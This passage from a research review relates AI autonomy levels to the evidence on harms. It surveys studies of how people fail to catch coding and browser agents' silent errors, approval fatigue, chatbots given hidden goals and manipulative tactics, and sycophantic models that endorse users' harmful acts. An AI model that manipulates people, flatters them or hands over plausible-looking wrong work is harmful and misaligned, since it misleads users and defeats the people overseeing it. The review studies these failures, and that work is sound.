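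This rule can override autonomy. In their illustrative scores, a decision-support system that only advises averages 1.42, low enough to avoid the high-risk tier, but the rule puts it in that tier because such systems may handle regulated medical or financial data. An agent that executes purchases and payments is rated medium risk, although it has more autonomy. The rule also gives an odd result for the unsupervised calculator agent, which would automatically be high risk even though it can only do arithmetic.

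The payment agent's score is doubtful. The ARC rubric gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority", which would put an agent that makes payments in the high-risk tier, but the illustrative table gives it a 1, the score for read-only or advisory systems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that different users may reach different results, and they present the scores as illustrations, not assessments of real systems. The decimals come from averaging these judgements, and the framework doesn't measure how much harm each level causes.

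Engineers who run computer networks and cloud services have a more concrete approach. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) defines each autonomy level by three lists: the tools an agent may use to read information, the tools it may use to change something, and the checks it can't bypass. An agent at a low level might search logs after a service slows down and suggest a cause. An agent at a higher level might also undo a recent software update, but only after automated policy checks. It would have to start with a small part of the system and be able to restore the previous state if things got worse. Because each level specifies access and safeguards, this approach avoids some of the problems with scales that grade independence alone.

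Bilal and colleagues also asked whether the evidence for safety keeps up with the authority given to agents. In the 185 publications and standards they reviewed, the evidence is comparatively strong for systems that read and diagnose, but much less complete for systems that change configurations or run parts of a network without waiting for a person. The researchers label their own scheme of tools and checks as a synthesis and don't count it as evidence.

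## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied how well people catch a machine's errors, often using simulated cockpits and control rooms. Many of their experiments vary only how much of the task the machine does, which is the comparison needed to link autonomy levels to harms. Newer experiments on people overseeing AI agents rarely vary the autonomy level, but they measure more directly how many of the agent's mistakes people catch.

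### The hardest work with the least practice

Automation often leaves people with the parts of a job that are hardest to do well. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) traced this to how engineers design industrial plants. They automate what they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Usually the operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

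Taking over requires unusual skill because something has already gone wrong, but skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may perform like an inexperienced one. That operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing, but a sudden alarm leaves no time for that. The first supervisors of automated plants could draw on years of manual work, which later generations won't have.

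Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell when a decision is wrong. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", since a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide the fault until nobody can fix it.

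Psychologists use the term "complacency" for the drop in monitoring after a machine has performed well for a long time, and "automation bias" for the habit of relying on the machine instead of looking for other information. Automation bias leads people to miss a problem because no alarm went off, or to follow wrong advice.

### More automation, better routine work and worse recovery

To study how much worse these problems get with each additional piece of automation, which Bainbridge's argument leaves open, researchers need a way to rank systems. Many use the model of Parasuraman and colleagues, which has a separate scale of automation for each of four stages of a task. In medicine, a system might draw attention to abnormal symptoms (gathering information), combine them into a diagnosis (analyzing it), recommend a treatment (deciding) and give the drug through an infusion pump (acting). At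 the deciding stage, in order of increasing automation, a computer might offer several options, choose one unless a person vetoes it, or choose without asking.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues used this model in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage or covered later stages. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by automation and by how well people did, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means people always did better with more automation, and −1 means they always did worse.

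| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while the automation worked, but worsened it when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The result for workload just misses statistical significance. The result for situation awareness is also uncertain, because four of the 11 experiments found no effect and two found that awareness improved. Since the method uses only rankings, the correlations show how consistently performance rose or fell, but not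 by how much.

The trade-off was steeper in the six experiments that compared systems that stop at analysis with systems that also decide. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation and so can take over more easily. But the −0.90 is less solid than it looks, because the results they list for individual experiments imply that it comes from only two of the six. Onnasch and Manzey, two of the meta-analysis's four authors, helped run both.

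*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment on a later stage that supports the same conclusion. A computer found and identified targets for a pilot. People responded faster on a monitoring task when the pilot kept the final decision to release the weapon than when the computer did everything.

The line between analyzing and deciding falls within advisory use. A chatbot that summarizes a patient's test results is analyzing, while one that recommends a treatment is already on the deciding side, even though a doctor makes the final decision. Both are consultants, at Level 2 on Morris and colleagues' scale. If the finding carries over to AI, a large part of the increase in risk happens within advisory use, and the autonomy levels don't reflect it.

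The results of the meta-analysis are also more consistent with harm that rises with the degree of automation, particularly steeply in the middle of the range, than with harm that peaks there. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which people could have the benefits without the harm, although earlier researchers had proposed medium automation as the best compromise.

### The dispute over levels

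Some specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, doubt that levels of automation are a useful concept. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over levels of autonomy. It argued that the levels focus too much on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. Even Sheridan, who helped invent the original ten levels, was surprised by how seriously people took them.

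In a 2018 exchange in a human factors journal, the engineer David Kaber questioned whether models built on stages and levels had enough evidence to guide design. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed, writing that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems and that researchers should study the problems designers of real systems face instead of constrained, artificial tasks. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended levels as a key part of designing autonomous systems. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could answer some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens had a stake in the question because he co-wrote both the 2000 model and the 2014 meta-analysis.

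The critics have a point about the evidence, because only three of the 18 experiments tested experts in realistic simulations and most of the others used students. Onnasch and colleagues found no difference between experts and novices, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference. Endsley's point still holds, because designers have to decide how much a system does whether or not that decision predicts human error well.

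### How many of an agent's mistakes people catch

Experiments with AI agents began recently and are mostly small. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to write six short functions with a coding agent, which edited the file directly. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained what was wrong. On the last two it passed the check but contained a silent defect. The instructions had warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

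Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the required check, so laziness doesn't explain the defects they left unfixed. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its work might not have. In about half of the cases, participants ran a test that revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realize what the result meant.

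Participants had also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects that got through. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need the skills for the work that the machine now does for them. However, success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% reflects the researchers' choice of defects as much as how people perform in general.

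Obvious failures made people more careful, as Bainbridge would have expected, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Results also improved from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how they did. Feedback or practice may explain the improvement.

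People do little better with agents that use a web browser. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

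The third study tested whether a new display would help people catch an agent's wrong answers. Participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, using either the agent's ordinary log or the new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log. In the second study, participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A plausible list of steps can apparently reassure people without helping them find the mistake.

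*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) is more favorable to oversight. Unlike most of the newer experiments, it compares working alone with supervising an agent. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. Each of 22 participants did half of the tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, doing the other half. The researchers report that supervision improved the results on 14 websites, but their published rates show an improvement on ten, no change on four and a decline on two. On the site with the pre-ticked box, people avoided the trick 33% of the time when working alone and 80% when supervising.

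Supervisors did better partly because Operator was good at avoiding the tricks, and partly because they stopped the task when Operator did something unexpected. But they noticed slightly less manipulation themselves, reporting none in 66% of the tasks they supervised, against 59% of those they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. This resembles the lumberjack effect, in that people got better results while the agent did well but were less aware of what it might be missing.

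The closest thing to an experiment on levels of oversight is *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In it, 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the person. Agents took fewer problematic actions when they and the people worked from a plan, but people's ability to stop such actions once they had started did not improve as much. In another experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan before it carried out everyday tasks such as booking trips. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, editing the plan did not lead people to trust the agent appropriately.

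### Approval requests

Many agents ask for permission before they do something risky, and a common worry is that frequent requests tire people. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 incident reports to problems with user review, the most common being that users had switched on automatic approval. Both papers describe ordinary use, where people who get more requests may also have more work or riskier agents. To test whether frequent requests are the cause, an experiment would have to give the same people the same tasks with few requests and with many, and count the bad actions they approve.

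The dark-pattern experiment suggests that the frequency of an agent's requests isn't the only problem. In sessions of about an hour, participants almost always examined Operator's action when it explicitly asked them to confirm. When the researchers ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the trick on 11 websites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Supervisors avoided the trick more than 90% of the time on each of the 11, but only 25% to 82% of the time on the five. So most of the failures happened where the agent had handed the decision to a person. Those five tricks were also difficult for people working alone.

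An approval request may not contain what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes prompts that show a command but not its effect on the user's files. Approving a command to run a setup script, for example, authorizes whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the broader point that judging an action may require information from outside it, such as what the agent did earlier. Delegating a task also shifts a person's attention from whether it is safe to whether it is done, according to *Are You Sure?* (2026), which studies attackers who deceive users through their own agents.

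### From cockpits to language models

The older experiments mostly concern machines that do a narrow task in a fixed way, so a supervisor can learn what normal operation looks like. An AI agent chooses its own steps. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, points out that an agent can go wrong both when it turns a goal into a plan and when it turns the plan into actions. A supervisor therefore has to check that the agent understood the request and that each step worked.

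Bainbridge suggested displays that show plant operators the target values, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people revise their targets during a task. One participant asked an agent for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, noticed that it had found only five of the six, and decided that five was probably enough. An experimenter who counts errors would call this a failure of oversight, though the user was satisfied.

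In the nine older experiments on recovery, the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. When coding and browser agents fail, they more often deliver finished work that looks right, so people have trouble noticing that anything is wrong. The −0.34 for performance after a breakdown is therefore a poor guide to how many of an agent's mistakes people will miss. Situation awareness is a closer match, because Onnasch and colleagues included errors such as following incorrect advice in that measure, but the evidence for it is weaker.

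Some of the differences make agents easier to supervise. A programmer can take as long as the deadline allows, whereas a pilot may have seconds to respond. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. People can also act before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance and worked out plans with their agents, as well as monitoring them and reviewing the results. Chen and colleagues found that planning reduced problematic actions, which suggests that this early work is worthwhile.

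But people may also be less vigilant in everyday use than in these experiments. Four of the six tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set contained a defect, and half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong. Few people would keep using an agent that failed so often. A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, and research on vigilance and complacency suggests that people would catch a smaller share of them. This effect comes from the agent's capability, so it would appear even if the agent's level of autonomy stayed the same.

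## Experiments on people who take advice from AI

An AI that only gives advice can do little harm unless somebody believes it. Morris and colleagues list three harms at the advisory level: over-trust, radicalization and targeted manipulation. All three depend on an AI changing what people believe or how sure they are of it. Researchers have measured such changes in experiments with thousands of participants. In many of these experiments, researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for an opinion and then measure how far people move toward it.

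### How far a chatbot can move opinions

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

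Preferences between election candidates moved less, at least in the United States. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on a study in *Nature* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports that 2,306 US citizens talked to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The Star's *Studies* (2025) agrees, but Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives 2.3 points for Trump voters and almost four for Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot.

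The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. The chatbots moved people there about 10 points toward a candidate they had opposed. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland reported a change in voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. All participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, but voters outside an experiment may not know this.

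*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more if they did well against the AI. The chatbots still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

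Most of the change fades. In the British experiments of 2025, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, as did about a third of the effect in the US election experiment. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and by then the humans' effect was no longer detectable. These experiments tested single conversations, so they can't show what happens to people who talk to the same chatbot every day for years.

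### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The autonomy level was the same throughout, because the chatbot talked and the participant decided what to think. Persuasiveness still varied a lot, so something other than autonomy must explain the variation.

A model's persuasiveness depends partly on its capability. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models moved opinions about 1.6 points further for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. How developers refined a model after that training mattered more. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size but were refined differently, and the later one moved opinions 3.5 points further, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

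Small chatbots can also be persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Chatbots told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than chatbots given the basic instruction. Instructions to tell personal stories or appeal to people's moral values worked less well. In general, the prompts and training methods that increased persuasion also led chatbots to make more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

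That is only a correlation, but the 2026 contest with human persuaders includes a stricter test. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims may not fully explain this, since shorter and slower messages also give people more time to think of objections.

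Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was only 62% when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. David Rand, who worked on both the British experiments and the election study, told Science News that a chatbot that needs a huge number of facts will eventually "run out of good ones". Falsehood itself didn't seem to make the claims more persuasive, since one model that the researchers told to make up information made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

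More advanced models won't necessarily make fewer inaccurate claims. When the researchers gave models the same further training, the larger ones were more accurate, but this pattern didn't hold among the leading commercial models. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate. The rate was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which was released over two years earlier.

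### Whether "targeted" is the right word

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalization made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, by 0.43 points on average. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and political affiliation. No method added more than one point. If an AI could use what it knows about somebody to find the argument that will work on that person, as the term "targeted manipulation" suggests, personalization should have added much more.

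Other experiments have had mixed results on whether personalizing messages makes them more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), participants gave higher ratings to AI-written political messages that matched their ideology, and were willing to donate more to politicians who used them. The difference in donations was small, at about $2 out of $100 for a typical difference in ideology (one standard deviation). Matz and colleagues asked people how persuasive a message was, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether opinions had changed. People may rate a message that matches their ideology as persuasive without changing their minds,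 particularly if they already agreed with it.

Even without a profile, a chatbot can adapt to a person by answering their objections. The personalization experiments measure only what a profile adds to this, and that benefit is small. Answering objections may explain some of the advantage of conversation over a fixed message, although conversations can also include more claims.

"Targeted" fits Lassiter and Bent's examples, such as recommender systems and advertisements, better than it fits chatbots. The evidence suggests that chatbots' ability to persuade doesn't depend on detailed knowledge of each person, so the harm may depend mostly on how many people a chatbot talks to, and for how long. The experiments paid people to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would volunteer for a long, fact-filled political discussion.

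### Actions, and models told to manipulate

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots can change what people do, which is different from changing their opinions. The chatbots asked UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

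Findings about opinions are a poor guide to which chatbot will get people to act, because the strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, presenting facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the chatbot combine all the others, raised it by 23.7 points. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed mainly among those who didn't.

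*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example through false promises or a false sense of urgency. About a third of participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them toward a risky investment fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to the same model, also with a hidden goal, but with instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest read cards with arguments that favored one side. Participants could then act on their decision, for instance by investing a small bonus.

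| Subject | Effect on beliefs | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbots changed beliefs more often than the cards did, with no clear difference between them | Both led more people to agree to sign a petition; no clear effect on donations |
| Finance | Both chatbots did better than the cards; the manipulative one strengthened existing beliefs more often than the other | Both led more people to invest their bonus; no clear effect on requests for professional advice |
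| Health | The manipulative chatbot reversed more beliefs than the other chatbot or the cards; the other chatbot strengthened beliefs less often than the cards | No clear effect |

In the public policy conversations, the chatbot with manipulative instructions used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the chatbot without those instructions. The tactics usually made no detectable difference to the outcome, but appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, and speaking badly of other groups was associated with more.

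This doesn't show that manipulation is harmless. Both chatbots concealed their goal, which many people would already consider manipulative, and no group talked to a chatbot that openly argued for one side. The experiments can therefore measure the added effect of the tactics, but not the effect of concealing the goal.

The topic made more difference than the tactics. With the same model and level of autonomy, the chatbots were most effective in finance and least effective in health. Part of the gap may be because the health cards used for comparison presented their arguments as reviews from other people and were unusually convincing. Participants also described the chatbot as more repetitive and less knowledgeable when discussing health, perhaps because of Gemini's health safeguards.

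### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

The most direct way to measure over-trust is to give people both correct and incorrect advice and count how often they follow each. The persuasion experiments test this less directly, because their chatbots mixed true and false claims.

People were bad at telling true claims from false ones. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had "lied or made things up". False claims contributed as much as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and were about as persuasive. If people had adjusted their trust to the quality of the information, false claims should have persuaded them less.

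The same participants also talked to humans and could have missed their false claims just as easily, so the problem isn't specific to AI. But the AI made roughly eight times as many checkable claims per conversation as even the coached debaters did, too many for anyone to check at that speed. The result resembles the automation bias of people who supervise machines.

Telling people that advice comes from an AI doesn't seem to help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington says knowing more about AI might help, and her research suggests that people who are more familiar with how models work are harder to persuade. But this is a correlation, and doesn't show that teaching people about AI would protect them.

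### Flattering advice

People may also rely on an AI because it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

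The researchers tested how such flattery affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dilemma, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of those actions.

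| Experiment | Belief in being right, with flattery | Willingness to repair the relationship, with flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed source | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship included apologizing, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behavior. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. A warm, human-like tone did not affect these judgments.

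Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live experiment they were 13% more inclined to return to the flattering chatbot with similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view. Cheng and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to remove a trait that users like, and that training a model to satisfy its users may strengthen the trait.

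It's less clear that flattery did harm in the live experiment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint that they deliberately chose ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts. Some participants may therefore have had nothing to apologize for. The case is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where many people had independently judged that the person was in the wrong. There was also no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may be because the critical chatbot made people more apologetic. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

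In one of the experiments, an AI wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from a person and the other half that it came from an AI. Participants who thought the advice came from an AI trusted its source less and rated the advice lower, but it influenced them just as much. A survey that asks people whether they trust AI could therefore miss a lot of over-reliance.

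Cheng and colleagues also gave the models statements about harmful actions, including deception and forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models endorsed 47% of them. If developers did not intend this, it is a documented case of misalignment in advisory use, and is evidence against the view that misalignment begins at Level 5.

### Radicalization

There is much less evidence that chatbots radicalize people. The table's example was a recommender system, and even strong evidence that recommenders radicalize people would be little guide to the effects of chatbots, because recommenders keep supplying material users didn't ask for, while chatbots mostly answer questions. Researchers also can't ethically try to radicalize participants, and the closest outcome they have measured is belief in conspiracy theories.

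Much of this research set out to reduce such beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that talking to a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to theories about events that were still developing.

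Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that people were no less susceptible to a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory than to one that debunked it. But debunking produced more of the large changes in belief. It also greatly improved the social media posts that participants wrote as an exercise, while promoting a conspiracy theory had little effect on the posts. Later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy belief.

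Safeguards greatly reduced the risk without any change in autonomy. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Whether a chatbot spreads such beliefs therefore depends heavily on its training and on who writes its instructions.

Radicalization goes further than believing a conspiracy theory, and usually involves a lasting commitment to an extreme cause and sometimes violence. The petition experiments resemble it more closely in one respect, because the chatbots mainly got people to act for a cause they already supported. But signing a petition is easy and lawful, and a seven-minute conversation is a poor model of a process that may take months. Lawsuits over chatbot advice and records of real conversations involve longer contact and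 more serious harm, but they have no control group.

### An adviser to one person and an agent for another

Participants in these experiments had full control over their decisions, but many still accepted false claims or became less willing to apologize. Human control is therefore not enough to prevent manipulation or over-trust, and both can appear by Level 2. The persuasion and sycophancy experiments kept the AI's autonomy constant, so they can't show whether either harm peaks at Level 2 or gets worse at higher levels.

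It's also unclear whose relationship with an AI should determine its autonomy level. The level describes how a system works with its user, but the person a chatbot persuades may not be its user in any ordinary sense. In one experiment from the contest with human persuaders, an AI raised money for the charity Save the Children. Measured against a neutral conversation, it raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. The AI was at most an adviser to potential donors, since they decided whether to give, but it was an agent for the fundraiser because it did a canvasser's whole job by itself.

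Greater AI autonomy on the fundraiser's side might not make each conversation more persuasive, but it would let a campaign hold far more conversations because nobody would have to supervise each one. Total harm could therefore grow with autonomy even if the harm per conversation stayed the same. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

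*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) comes closer to the missing comparison. In its experiment, an AI took part in a text conversation on the participant's behalf, at one of three levels of autonomy. At the lowest, it drafted messages and the participant had to approve or edit each one. At the middle level, it did most of the work itself but left critical decisions to the participant. At the highest, it sent everything automatically while the participant watched. The researchers studied trust and privacy concerns, which are attitudes to the agent. Researchers could use the same design with financial or medical recommendations, some of them wrong, to measure how often people let the wrong ones through at each level.

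## Experiments on people who work with AI or delegate to it

AI can affect people in ways that depend little on whether they believe it. People who talk to a chatbot every day may become attached to it, people who let AI do their work may not learn how to do it, and people who give AI instructions may ask it to do dishonest things they would hesitate to do themselves. Morris and colleagues place attachment at Level 3 and the loss of skills at Level 1, but their table doesn't include dishonesty.

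### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes of use with three types of conversation. Participants typed, spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice or spoke to one with a more engaging voice. They could talk about anything, had personal conversations or kept to impersonal subjects.

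None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Fang and colleagues had reported some differences between conditions in the first version of their paper, in March 2025, but these did not hold up in the revised version. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, spent less time with others and depended on it more, whatever condition they were in.

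Nobody assigned participants to heavy use, however, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found some evidence for both explanations. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, they found only the reverse, that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

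Everyone in Fang and colleagues' experiment used a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one. Trials that include a group without a chatbot have mostly found little effect in either direction. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Participants attributed some human qualities even to the word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the games were more habit-forming than the chatbot in the four weeks after the study.

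UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment with 296 new university students. Chatting with a supportive AI "friend" reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, while texting a randomly chosen fellow student did reduce it. In the earlier *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt about a fifth less lonely after talking to a chatbot than before. These findings could both be true if talking to a chatbot cheers people up briefly without changing the rest of their lives.

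### Attachment without shared work

Morris and colleagues associate parasocial relationships with collaboration. But a companion chatbot has little power to act and usually doesn't work on a task with its user, so attachment to one may come from the conversation instead.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this more directly than Fang and colleagues did, because they varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. They adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to create five versions. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for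 four weeks. They also assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy debates.

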